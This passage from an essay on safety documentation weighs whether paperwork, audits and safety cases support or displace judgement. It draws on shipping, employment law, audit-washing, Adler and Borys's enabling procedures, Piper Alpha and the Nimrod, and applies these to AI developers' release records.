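The interviews suggest that paperwork can displace judgement in several ways. Most obviously, it takes time. The captain of a bulk carrier complained that he spent hours on reports and checklists when he should have been a good sailor. Managers who concentrate on the hazards listed in the system may also overlook others. Fear of blame affects what people write, too. The manager of a fish farm wanted a procedure for every task, because if something went wrong without one, "one gets hung". A manager with that fear writes for a future inquiry rather than for the crew. Many interviewees thought the procedures existed mainly for liability and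 could be ignored in practice.

Critics also worry that people lose the skill of handling exceptions. An unforeseen emergency calls for experience and improvisation, and someone who has spent years following written steps will have had less chance to develop either. This is plausible, but it relies more on inference than the critics' other claims. The captains could describe the hours they lost and the blame they feared, but people may not notice a skill fading until they need it. Some captains protect their crews by handling all procedures and reports themselves, which takes up their own time.

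Frontier developers in Illinois likewise face outside audits of frameworks they designed themselves. Small shipping firms buy ready-made systems because they lack the staff to design their own, but frontier developers have plenty of specialists. They therefore seem less likely to use an off-the-shelf framework than to carefully write one that commits them only to what an auditor can easily confirm.

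Størkersen would like regulators to collect existing information, such as engine logs and satellite navigation data, so that crews write fewer reports. She also suggests replacing some audits with trust in professional judgement.

### When trusted professionals fail

O'Neill mentioned Harold Shipman in passing, as a reason people might give for no longer trusting doctors. His case is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on professional judgement. Shipman was a family doctor near Manchester whose patients and colleagues trusted him for more than twenty years. In 2000 a jury convicted him of murdering 15 patients, and a public inquiry later put his victims at more than 200. He had falsified patients' notes to make deaths look natural, but his practice's computer had stored the time of each entry, and prosecutors used those times as evidence against him.

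The paperwork had a mixed record in his case. A second doctor had to sign a form before each cremation, and for years the doctors who did this found nothing wrong, much as Power might have predicted. But doctors at a neighbouring practice also noticed through these forms how many of his patients were dying.

Honest people make errors of judgement too, and if they keep no record, nobody can find out how the errors happened. The OpenAI engineers who missed the significance of the unauthorised traffic were presumably competent and doing their best. Without a record of what they saw, the company could not have learned much from their mistake.

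The crowding-out argument also depends on there being a professional judgement worth protecting. O'Neill's examples are nurses, teachers and police officers, whose professions have aims independent of what their managers want. Medicine has licensing bodies and a long tradition of doctors judging one another. The two managers who approved the filter work for a company that makes money when it releases the model, and no licensing body will review their decision. They may still have judged well, but a critic who wants to remove the paperwork needs to explain what would restrain them instead.

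Much of the evidence for crowding out also shows that people complain about paperwork without showing that it does harm. Power and O'Neill wrote essays and lectures, and Størkersen quotes people who dislike paperwork and so have a reason to think it dangerous. They can know how many hours a checklist took but not whether it prevented an accident, and interviews cannot settle whether ships with thicker manuals have more accidents. Størkersen says that audits and safety management systems have many benefits, which she leaves to other studies. Still, people in different jobs describe the same pattern, and a captain is well placed to know that he is writing reports when he should be looking after the ship.

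### How procedures became proof in court

The best evidence of symbolic compliance comes from American employment law. Congress banned job discrimination in 1964 but did not make clear how employers could show that they were complying. The sociologist Lauren Edelman, with Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger, described what followed in *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999). Professional advisers promoted internal grievance procedures that looked a little like courts. Employers adopted these procedures to reduce costs and to signal that they obeyed the law, and judges then adjusted their idea of fairness to include them. "Endogeneity" in the title refers to regulated organisations helping to decide what the law means.

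Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, examined how judges treated structures such as grievance procedures, staff evaluations and anti-harassment policies in a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Deference to these structures increased over the period, until judges were inferring from the mere presence of these structures that an employer had not discriminated. Deference was most likely where the person suing had little power, or where the legal theory required the judge to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly.

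A court dealing with an AI accident might be unable to tell whether a company's managers took a risk seriously, but it could see that the company had a published framework, a board committee and a clean audit. If the FRONTIER Act passed, a developer's lawyers would have a strong incentive to present the annual compliance audit as proof of care.

A random sample of over a thousand opinions is much stronger evidence than a set of interviews. But the sample shows what judges wrote, not how much discrimination occurred inside the firms. Employers' procedures may also have improved over the 35 years, in which case some of the deference was deserved. Edelman and colleagues object to judges crediting the structures even when an employer has discriminated.

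A symbolic policy can sometimes have real effects. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay by Catherine Albiston, who had worked with Edelman on the court study, treats it as an open question when such structures might work. They might work when someone holds the company to its policy. An employee can quote an anti-harassment policy to the manager who is breaking it, even if the company adopted it for show, just as OpenAI's critics quoted its framework. This helps most when someone outside the company can rule on the dispute. If the only outside forum is a court that already treats the policy as proof of good conduct, the employee may be worse off than with no policy.

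### Audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu applied a similar worry to AI in a 2022 paper on "audit washing", in which a company uses an audit to look responsible without becoming so. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues mention only briefly the danger that audits will serve as a smokescreen, but they describe a case that illustrates it. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit of some of its tools from a consultancy called ORCAA. HireVue defined the audit's scope and how far its results would reach. It later announced changes, including an end to its analysis of applicants' faces, but only after a campaign group filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings and said the audit was too general to support any specific demand.

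Birhane and colleagues call an auditor "internal" if it has a contract with the company it examines, even if it is a separate firm. The auditors that companies are hiring under the White House accord would be internal by this definition, although the accord calls them external. The definition draws attention to who can end the relationship. It also matters who controls the evidence. Kun observes that a forum can often get detailed information only if the company it is judging cooperates.

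Birhane and colleagues surveyed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultancies and governments. Only some of these audits led to what the researchers would count as accountability. Journalists' audits had the most impact. Reporters had no contract with the companies and usually no inside access, but they named specific products and published their findings, which regulators and courts sometimes acted on. The effect of the consultancies' work was mostly unclear. One law firm in the survey, Luminos.Law, advertises its audits as "privileged and confidential", so outsiders cannot tell whether the audits change anything.

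This comparison is somewhat biased toward journalism, because a newspaper announces its successes, while a consultant who privately persuades a client to fix a product may be unable to mention it. HireVue's audit also had some value, because critics could compare the parts that became known with what the company said about them.

### Why the remedies conflict

Those who worry most about audit-washing want outsiders to have more power. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that internal audits easily turn into "safety-washing", and that external audits help only if credible standards exist, which they do not expect the industry to produce itself. Farley and Lansang (2025), drawing on financial auditing, propose that governments require AI audits and oversee professional auditors, who would carry them out to established standards. Birhane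 and colleagues suggest publishing audit results and attaching heavier consequences to them. They describe Britain's Information Commissioner's Office as an example of an auditor with real power. It can investigate how an organisation handles personal data, and it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

None of this would help the captain of the bulk carrier. Auditors in Norwegian shipping already have considerable power, and fear of failing their audits is one reason companies buy manuals that nobody on board can use. O'Neill also observed that the new accountability had "quite sharp teeth". Stiffer penalties for missing documents would probably give the safety lead more questions to answer and make her answers more guarded. She needs someone to delete the questions that nobody uses.

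However, deleting questions would not stop a company like HireVue from controlling the scope of its own audit. Requiring less documentation would not make the company more honest, and its critics would lose a document they could have checked. Trusting professional judgement, as Størkersen suggests, is also poor advice when a company is judging its own product.

O'Neill's intelligent accountability would partly address both complaints by replacing standard indicators with independent judges who understand the work. Such judges could disregard a polished document with no real work behind it, and would not need sixty answers to understand a filter. But they would need access to the company, as well as time and experience, which cost money. New York City's compulsory audits of hiring tools are narrower. They centre on particular bias calculations, which an auditor can complete without assessing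 the product as a whole.

A regulator therefore has to find out which problem a company has before trying to fix it, and asking the staff will reveal one problem much more readily than the other. The safety lead will complain about her form. The compliance officer won't, because his takes twenty minutes and has never caused any trouble. To find out that his answers are empty, someone would have to compare them with the test results.

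## The case that the effect depends on how requirements are designed

On a third view, written requirements can support judgement or displace it, and their design matters more than their number. A safety lead may resent a sixty-question form and still be glad, six months later, that somebody kept a good one-page record of a filter.

The theory behind this view began as an attempt to explain conflicting findings about workplace rules. In 1978, Denise Rousseau found that more written rules were associated with more stress and absence and less innovation at an electronics firm and a radio station. In 1981, Dennis Organ and Charles Greene found that written rules on balance reduced alienation among technical professionals, mainly by making their roles clearer. In *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996), Adler and Borys argued that researchers had measured how much a workplace wrote down but paid too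 little attention to the kind of procedures it wrote.

### The amount of procedure and its type

Adler and Borys use "formalisation" to mean the extent of written rules, procedures and instructions. Enabling formalisation helps employees master their work, while coercive formalisation tries to force effort and compliance from employees whom managers do not trust. Either type can come in any amount. A small firm with no manual and a domineering owner is coercive, and a car plant that documents every movement on the line can be enabling. The amount should still suit the work, since routine tasks can bear more written procedure than unusual ones.

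Adler and Borys took their four features of an enabling procedure from research on equipment. In the 1970s, Xerox's photocopiers became so complicated that people walked away from paper jams rather than try to clear them. Xerox found it impossible to build a foolproof machine, so its designers made copiers that showed users how the parts worked, and people learned to clear the jams themselves. Adler and Borys thought a written procedure with the four features could help its users in the same way.

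An enabling procedure allows repair, meaning that users can put things right when the procedure fails, while under a coercive one, any departure is suspect. At one company with an international quality certificate, engineers wrote the procedures and workers had to sign them like contracts. Management wanted an audit trail, but the workers saw it as "a way for the higher-ups to cover their asses" and secretly worked around the procedures. At NUMMI, a Californian car plant that General Motors and Toyota ran together, workers timed their own tasks and wrote up the best methods with their supervisors. A departure from a method was taken to mean that either the worker needed training or the method needed changing.

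An enabling procedure also explains the reasons for its steps and helps users judge how well they are doing. Adler and Borys call this internal transparency. For example, a product development manual can print the best completed example so far beside each blank form. In one company, design teams competed to have their documents chosen as the examples. Global transparency means employees can see how their task fits into the whole. Under a coercive system, only managers can see this, and an employee who makes a suggestion may never learn who rejected it or why. NUMMI told workers how it would assess their suggestions and how far each one had progressed.

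The remaining feature is flexibility, which allows justified departures. One company discovered that engineers in a hurry were secretly skipping steps in its process for changing existing designs. A task force found that some of those steps were unnecessary in some cases, so it wrote four versions of the process, with guidance on choosing between them. Engineers could then skip those steps openly. This should also help outsiders, because records of the process no longer have to show skipped steps as completed.

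### Writing a procedure and putting it to use

Adler and Borys thought procedures were more likely to have these features if the people who would use them took part early, tried out drafts and kept revising them. This was not normal practice in engineering. Harold Salzman had reviewed more than 200 American books and textbooks on equipment design and found no discussion of what designers might gain by involving users. One worker at NUMMI, who had worked for General Motors on the same site, followed the plant's procedures "because it makes sense", and was proud that management had left the procedures to the people doing the job.

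Managers can still use a good procedure to coerce people. One company built a tracking system to show everyone how engineering changes were progressing. Within months, managers under pressure to speed up were using it to badger their own engineers and disparage rival departments. A senior manager insisted that procedures were "tools, not weapons", because he feared that engineers would start gaming the system. AI companies could misuse records in the same way. For example, a field for recording doubts stops being useful once a manager counts the entries and asks why one team has so many.

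Adler and Borys expected coercive procedures to be common because managers usually have more power than their staff and can pass blame down to them, and because organisations that face no outside test of their performance tend to turn inward and fall into infighting. They thought competition could encourage enabling procedures, since a company under pressure needs its employees' ideas. Frontier developers face competition, but the market tests whether their models are useful and provides much less evidence about whether their risk assessments were right.

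### Green tape

Leisha DeHart-Davis, who studies public management at the University of North Carolina, calls effective rules "green tape", in contrast to red tape. In her theory, such rules have five attributes: they are written down, following them serves their purpose, they impose no more control than that purpose needs, managers apply them consistently, and the people affected understand what they are for. The UNC School of Government's *Green Tape in Organizations* (2015) also advises managers to involve those people in designing the rules. The research behind it included interviews with more than 200 local government employees and surveys of over 2,000.

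Her list overlaps with the 1996 theory but values writing for its own sake, partly because a manager who has to write a rule down may notice that it makes no sense. *Written Versus Unwritten Rules* (DeHart-Davis, Chen and Little, 2013) found that written rules were more logical than unwritten ones and worked better, and that people complied with them more. DeHart-Davis's standard of consistency allows exceptions, and she objects only when some people are routinely exempt. An AI company could let teams skip a test for a good reason, as long as every team had that option and not just the one with the flagship model.

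*Formalization and Consistency Heighten Organizational Rule Following* (Borry, DeHart-Davis and colleagues, 2018) tested two of the five attributes, written form and consistent application. The researchers asked 150 public works managers whether they would obey a rule requiring them to suspend an employee without pay for repeated lateness. When the rule was written, 89% said they would, compared with 50% when it was unwritten. When it was applied consistently, 81% said they would, compared with 57% when it was applied inconsistently. The share was 97% when the rule was both written and consistently applied, and 34% when it was neither.

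The experiment found large effects on compliance, which Borry and colleagues distinguish from effectiveness. They concede that some people may find the rule too rigid. A manager who would have let the employee off, but now suspends him because the rule is in writing, is more compliant but has perhaps made a worse decision. Critics of paperwork could cite the same experiment as evidence that a written rule overrides judgement.

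A survey of 1,655 employees of two local governments gives more direct support for distinguishing the type of rules from the amount. In *Green Tape and Job Satisfaction*, DeHart-Davis, Davis and Mohr found that employees were more satisfied where managers applied rules consistently and the rules imposed about the right amount of control. How much was written down had no direct relationship with satisfaction. The survey cannot rule out that satisfied employees simply judge the rules more favourably.

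### Film crews and machine builders

In *Latitude or Latent Control?*, Bechky and Chung (2018) compared two work settings where skilled people depended on documents. Bechky had spent a year at a Silicon Valley semiconductor equipment manufacturer they call EquipCo, and had worked on four film projects, from a commercial to a Hollywood production with a budget of over $100 million.

EquipCo used official drawings to pass work from the engineers who designed a machine to the technicians who built prototypes, and then to the assemblers who made the final product. Managers constantly told people to "build to the print". But the drawings were often wrong, and most assemblers found them hard to read and rarely looked at them. They learned by watching the technicians or copying a machine a technician had built. People often solved a problem among themselves and then recorded the solution in the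 documents.

On the film sets, the shooting schedule changed daily. Senior crew members negotiated changes with the studio and sent it a daily report on the scenes filmed and script pages completed. Apart from that, the crew could act first and do the paperwork later. When a carting company failed to collect a pile of rubbish from Central Park, an assistant paid the workers on a passing sanitation truck $50 to take it, and the production had a form for claiming the money back.

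Bechky and Chung concluded that EquipCo's emphasis on accountability through documents led workers to hide their own ways of controlling quality. The machines still got built, and people in both workplaces did their paperwork without much complaint. In *When Bureaucracy Is Actually Helpful, According to Research*, an article for managers, Bechky and Chung suggest that workers accepted the paperwork partly because it helped them keep control of the tasks they cared about. But an investigator looking into a faulty machine would have found drawings of how the assemblers should have built it, even though they might have copied it from the machine next door.

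The two workplaces differed in much more than their paperwork. A film crew shares one set of working customs and breaks up after the shoot. EquipCo had three groups of unequal standing and needed to build the same machine again, so it had good reason to want exact drawings. The comparison suggests that people will be more open about how they work if their organisation recognises that they sometimes need to depart from the plan, but it offers little guidance on how to lay out a form.

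### One release record, written two ways

The two managers who approved the filter could have had either of the invented records below, a coercive one with five fields or an enabling one with six.

| Field | Coercive version | Enabling version |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Did the model pass the dangerous-request test? Yes/No | How many attempts gave usable help, out of how many? What number would have stopped the release? |
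| Safeguard | Confirm that an approved safeguard is in place. | Why should the filter catch these cases? Who has tried to get round it, and for how long? |
| Skipped steps | Obtain a vice-president's approval for any omission. | Which steps did you skip, and why was that reasonable for this model? |
| Doubts | Confirm that no concerns remain. | What are you least sure of, and what would settle it? |
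| Sign-off | I certify that I have followed the release procedure. | Who decided, who disagreed, and who will rely on this page next? |
| After release | (No field: the record closes on approval.) | When will you check this again? Which question here should we change? |

On the coercive version, the safety lead ticks "yes" for the test result because 4 failures in 300 fall below a limit the form does not state. The filter is on the approved list, so she confirms that too. If she has skipped a step, she can delay the release while she looks for a vice-president, or keep quiet. She can hardly complete the fourth field truthfully, since any honest team has some concerns. Her signature shows that she followed the procedure but not whether she thought the model was safe, and nobody has a reason to reopen the record until something goes wrong.

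The enabling version requires her to write down 4 out of 300 and the number that would have worried her. To answer the second question, she has to admit that nobody has tried to beat the filter, and she may decide to spend an afternoon trying before release. She can skip a test that makes no sense for this model if she explains why. The field for doubts gives the next team somewhere to start, and the question about who will rely on the page shows her why the answers matter. She can use the last field to report a useless question. If the company ignored these reports for a year, it would again be imposing a form on people who had no say in it.

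This version has only one more field but takes longer to complete. It also wouldn't stop the compliance officer from the other company, who could invent plausible paragraphs almost as easily as he ticks boxes. But he would have to make specific claims, and a reader with the test results could tell if they were false.

### Enabling for whom

Adler and Borys concede that formalisation cannot be enabling where an organisation's goals diverge from those of its employees. On the day of a release, the safety lead may want another week when the product manager does not. The product manager could use the field for skipped steps as permission to skip whatever is slow. OpenAI defended the release of its coding model by interpreting its own framework in a way that critics rejected, and flexible rules would leave more room for such disputes. A plain prohibition on skipping steps would help the safety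 lead more, even though the product manager would find it coercive.

Adler later revised the theory. Many scholars, following Max Weber, had argued that bureaucratic efficiency came with alienation, and the 1996 article argued that bureaucracy could be enabling instead. In *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy* (Adler, 2012), he drew on Marx to argue that it is usually enabling and coercive at once. An employer needs workers to cooperate in making something useful, but also needs to control them to profit from it, so the same procedure tends to serve both purposes. The question "who disagreed?" fits this account because it makes the managers take an objection seriously and also tells them who objected.

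The original theory also barely covers accountability to outsiders. It is meant to explain how employees feel about procedures, and Adler and Borys expressly set aside research on bureaucracy as a symbol because it revealed little about employees. But symbolic compliance is half of the case against paperwork, and it can occur even when employees are content with a procedure, as the compliance officer is with his template.

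A record that helps one reader may also be of little use to another. A regulator reviewing forty release records needs the figures in the same place in each one so that she can spot the odd one. The safety lead already knows the figures and would rather have space to explain them. An auditor wants a link to the raw test results. A frank answer about what the team is least sure of will help the next engineer, but also anyone who sues the company, so the company's lawyers would probably prefer something vaguer. Whoever designs a requirement therefore has to ask what the record will enable each reader to do. Sometimes two documents will be needed, as when the EU's AI Act requires model developers to write one version for the AI Office and another for firms that build on their models.

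### Questions of fact

Supporters of the design view can explain any result by crediting good design when a requirement works and blaming bad design when it fails. For the view to be worth much, they have to specify in advance which features matter, and the view then has to survive a test. Adler and Borys called for such tests. Their theory, the case for records and the case against paperwork lead to different predictions, so evidence could settle some of the disagreement.

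People disagree about whether safety cases make anything safer. If records support judgement, operators who have to argue that a rig or an aircraft is safe should discover hazards they had missed. Critics expect more documents like the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, in which the writers assume the aircraft is safe and then fill in the argument. If the effect depends on design, results should vary with who writes the case and whether anyone seriously tries to find flaws in it. Major accidents are rare, so counting them may not show who is right.

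The dispute about audits is over whether auditors find problems that the company did not already know about, and whether the company then changes what it does. A rising number of clean audits would not prove either, because symbolic compliance also produces clean audits.

Researchers can study how recording affects judgement more directly by asking some people, but not others, to justify a decision. People who expect to explain themselves might weigh the evidence more carefully, or they might choose whatever is easiest to defend. Which they do might depend on what they know about the reader.

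Finally, people disagree about how much companies lose by meeting these requirements. Hours and fees are fairly easy to count, but it is harder to know what staff would otherwise have done with the time. The company lost very little by having the safety lead spend two days on the form if she would otherwise have spent them in meetings, but it lost a great deal if she would have found the way round the filter.

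## Safety cases in oil, aviation and other industries

An oil company cannot run a platform in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case, the written argument that the platform is safe enough. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, and several other industries have since adopted them. These industries have a much longer record with safety cases than AI developers do, but it is hard to tell from that record whether requiring safety cases has made anything safer.

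### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On the evening of 6 July 1988, a pump failed on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and the night shift started the spare. They did not know that the day shift had taken a safety valve off the spare pump's pipework and covered the gap with a plate that was not gas-tight. Gas leaked out and caught fire, and the explosions and fires that followed killed 167 people. To prevent such accidents, the platform required a written permit for each maintenance job, which operators could check before starting a machine. The night shift never saw the permit for the valve work.

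Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. He found that staff routinely departed from the permit procedure and that government inspections had been too superficial to reveal this. His main recommendation was that each operator should have to submit a safety case. Drew Rae, who helped to distinguish safety work from the safety of work, explains the reasoning on his podcast, The Safety of Work. Regulators have limited knowledge, staff and access, so after a disaster they make the company convince them that it is managing safety properly.

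Regulations of 1992 put this into effect, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took over from the Department of Energy, which had also been responsible for promoting oil production. Under the new regime, an operator has to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which roughly means until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop the regime at the HSE, points out in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Cullen recommended keeping detailed rules as well, and got both kinds of regulation. But Wilkinson thinks rules alone could never have kept up with the technology, or with platforms that were nearly all different. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) gives the example of an apparently sensible regulation on fire-fighting water that did harm because it kept operators from concentrating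 the water where it would have worked best.

### Accidents and leaks after 1992

Zotov also argues that the regime worked, since major accidents used to recur in the North Sea and have now stopped. Britain has had no second Piper Alpha, but years can pass without a major accident even when platforms have no safety cases. Suppose a platform has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major accident each year, and writing a safety case halves it. Over ten years, 100 platforms would average one major accident without safety cases and half of one with them. The platforms without safety cases would still have a 37% chance of no major accident in that time.

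Oil and gas leaks are a better measure than disasters because they are much more common and can lead to disasters. The HSE's count of the larger leaks fell from well over a hundred a year in the late 1990s to 61 in 2008–09, then rose to 85 the next year under the same regime. The HSE began collecting these figures only in 1992, on Cullen's recommendation, so there is no similar series from before the change to compare them with. Injury figures go back further but are little help because, as Wilkinson explains, the number of workers who lose time to injuries does not track the risk of an explosion.

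Even with good leak data from before 1992, it would be hard to separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes after the Piper Alpha disaster. Operators had to fit emergency shut-off valves to their pipelines, workers gained elected safety representatives, the industry had a new regulator, and people working in it remembered the disaster. Any of these might have reduced leaks without safety cases.

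In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed what people in the industry believed the regime had done. Wilkinson quotes its finding of "good support" for the view that safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before writing one. Views on whether safety culture had improved were mixed but generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. These are only perceptions, but they fit the prediction that people who have to argue for safety will notice hazards they had missed.

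### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire began in a bay in the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, investigated for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and run onto a duct carrying very hot air. The aircraft's makers had fitted the duct in about 1969, extended it in about 1979 and added the permanent refuelling system in about 1989, so the danger had been there for years.

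The RAF had a safety case for the Nimrod that should have exposed the danger. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that it took nearly four years, from 2001 to 2005, and cost more than £400,000. According to the executive summary of his review, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

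BAE's engineers listed the fire hazard from the duct as Hazard H73 but never properly assessed it, and in their final reports it was still "Open" and "Unclassified". BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, its managers gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ's staff signed off the work without reading any of them.

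The ministry's team then had to deal with the hazards BAE had left open, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". An earlier RAF board of inquiry had noticed that the safety case treated fuel leaks as improbable, although the Nimrod fleet was having about 40 a year. The engineers who repaired those leaks worked at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base in Scotland. Haddon-Cave said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that nobody at Kinloss had helped write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed.

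Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that had no reason to read the reports closely. The safety case then reinforced the assumption, because three organisations had now signed a document that seemed to confirm it.

He was sure, with hindsight, that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the accident. *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, records BAE's response that the cause "will never finally be determined". But anyone who read as far as H73 could have seen without hindsight that it was still open, and asked why.

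### Haddon-Cave's "risk cases"

Haddon-Cave thought safety cases were invaluable when used properly, and he wanted the ministry to keep them in a different form. He proposed calling them "risk cases", to remind their authors to manage risk instead of assuming safety, and set out six principles whose initials spell SHAPED. Each principle addresses faults he had found in military safety cases generally.

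| Principle | Faults he had found |
|---|---|
| Succinct | Long, repetitive reports, sometimes padded to justify an invoice |
| Home-grown | Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft |
| Accessible | Documents on shelves or in databases that front-line staff could not easily reach |
| Proportionate | As much attention to trivial hazards as to catastrophic ones |
| Easy to understand | Obscure language, and diagrams that ran to several yards |
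| Document-lite | Searches through decades-old design papers that ignored the aircraft's age |

He also complained that auditors examined how a safety case was written and paid little attention to its substance. Lord Cullen, the judge who had brought safety cases to the North Sea, had heard similar complaints in 2001 when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. He found that railway companies' safety cases were becoming bureaucratic and that the companies relied too much on outside experts to write them. One former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails". Executives who had involved their employees told him they were surprised by how valuable the employees' contributions had been. This fits Adler and Borys's idea that procedures work better when their users help to write them.

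The principle that safety cases should be home-grown is probably the most important of the six, and the Nimrod is an awkward example of it. Haddon-Cave said in his 2017 speech that the Nimrod safety case was entirely outsourced, but according to his own review, the ministry's staff did the last phase and made the final mistake about H73. Bringing the work in-house would not have helped unless it had also involved the engineers at Kinloss. He did recommend this, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers.

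In 2013 he told Oil & Gas UK's Piper 25 conference that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. The new name did not last. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed risk cases and rejected them. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual for military aircraft, still describes safety cases and has a chapter on the Nimrod and other common pitfalls. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors has a similar appendix. Regulators clearly took the criticism seriously, but this guidance does not show that people now avoid the pitfalls.

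### Leveson's critique

In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised the presidential commission that investigated it. Many people were suggesting that America adopt safety cases, but she argued against them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011).

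Leveson's main objection to safety cases was confirmation bias. Someone who has to argue that a rig is safe will look for supporting evidence and tend to overlook evidence against it, and the reviewer may well do the same. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case free of this bias. The bias can be worse if engineers write the argument after finishing the design, when changes are expensive and everyone needs the design to be judged safe. Leveson's 2011 testimony to a Senate committee, *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it.

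She added practical objections in *NYTimes* (2014), a mailing-list message named after a newspaper article under discussion. A regulator who lets companies choose their own arguments has to be able to judge all of them. She once asked a European regulator how he could tell whether a company's risk calculations were reasonable if he did not understand the design, and he had no answer. Judging arguments also takes many staff. By her count, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, Norway had about 100 staff checking 105 installations, and America had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She had also received calls from companies that seemed to want to use safety cases to avoid rigorous standards.

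Finally, she argued that there was little scientific evidence that safety cases worked, and that some of the safest industries did not use them. Her favourite example was SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The navy had lost a submarine every two or three years until the programme began in 1963, and she told the Senate that it had lost none since. It did lose the *Scorpion* in 1968, though that submarine did not have full SUBSAFE certification. Her before-and-after argument also has the same weakness as the one Zotov makes for safety cases.

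### The replies

Some replies to this critique predate it. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, of the London safety consultancy Adelard, wrote in 2000 that engineers should build the safety case along with the system and maintain it throughout the system's life. On this view, an argument written after the design is finished is simply a bad safety case. Feakins and colleagues now make a similar complaint about safety cases for AI models.

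In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, questioned the contrast between safety cases and standards. He argued that an industry that certifies by standards relies on a generic safety case that nobody has written down. The committee that drew up the standard must have had reasons to think that the tests and documents it required would make software safe enough. If those reasons are unwritten, an engineer cannot easily tell whether they still hold for a new kind of aircraft. Wilkinson makes a simpler version of the point, that a rule-maker in effect promises people that they will be safe if they follow the rules.

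The Boeing 737 MAX supports this reply. American civil aviation is Leveson's model of an industry that is safe without safety cases. But *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing persuaded regulators that a new subsystem needed little scrutiny because a similar one had worked on a military tanker. The two versions differed in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people. A similar argument from past success had reassured people about the Nimrod.

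Wilkinson agreed with Leveson about confirmation bias but thought she had underrated the remedy of a regulator with the expertise to challenge each case. He also objected that she had cited no source for her claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases, and said that North Sea data did not support it. His defence of safety cases is reasonable for Britain, but it rather confirms her point about countries that cannot or will not pay for enough inspectors.

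Bloomfield and Rushby have since tried to deal with the bias directly, by having authors search for defeaters. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it holds, breaks a step in the argument. A research group at the University of York has a similar method, which *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) illustrates with an insulin pump. The engineer starts with the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use and divides it into claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Before going further, she has to look for challenges to what she has just written. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of a failure she has called impossible. An undercutting challenge gives a reason to doubt the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false.

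Forty fuel leaks a year would have rebutted the claim that Nimrod leaks were improbable, but the method would have worked only if somebody had gone to Kinloss and asked about leaks. Hawkins's pump example shows how to apply the method but doesn't show whether it leads anyone to build safer pumps.

Rae, who was then at York, replied to Leveson on the same mailing list. He saw no reason why safety cases, done properly, should not be better than prescriptive rules, but he was not convinced that any industry consistently did them properly, with the possible exception of rail. He compared them to a car that is very safe below 40 miles an hour but that everyone drives at 50, and wrote that at some point "I have to stop insisting it is a safe car".

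### What the reviews found

The main review of whether these methods work is a 2017 study for NASA by David Rinehart and two colleagues. They collected seven claims that supporters make, including that safety cases allocate responsibility and organise information better than older methods. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, also from York, point out that the NASA review relied on existing literature, very little of it systematic, and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. They judge the evidence for the value of safety cases to be weak, which is a significant concession because all three have built careers partly on safety cases. They add that weak evidence does not show that safety cases fail, and that researchers have not properly tested most other safety activities either.

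Health care offers some of the best evidence on how safety cases affect the people who write them. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* describes them as accepted best practice in British safety-critical industries. Sujan et al. (2016) compared six of those industries and were more cautious about copying the practice in health care. They suggested that hospitals might do better to use safety cases to set out their risks than to prove to a regulator that they were acceptably safe. The people writing them would then have less reason to hide problems.

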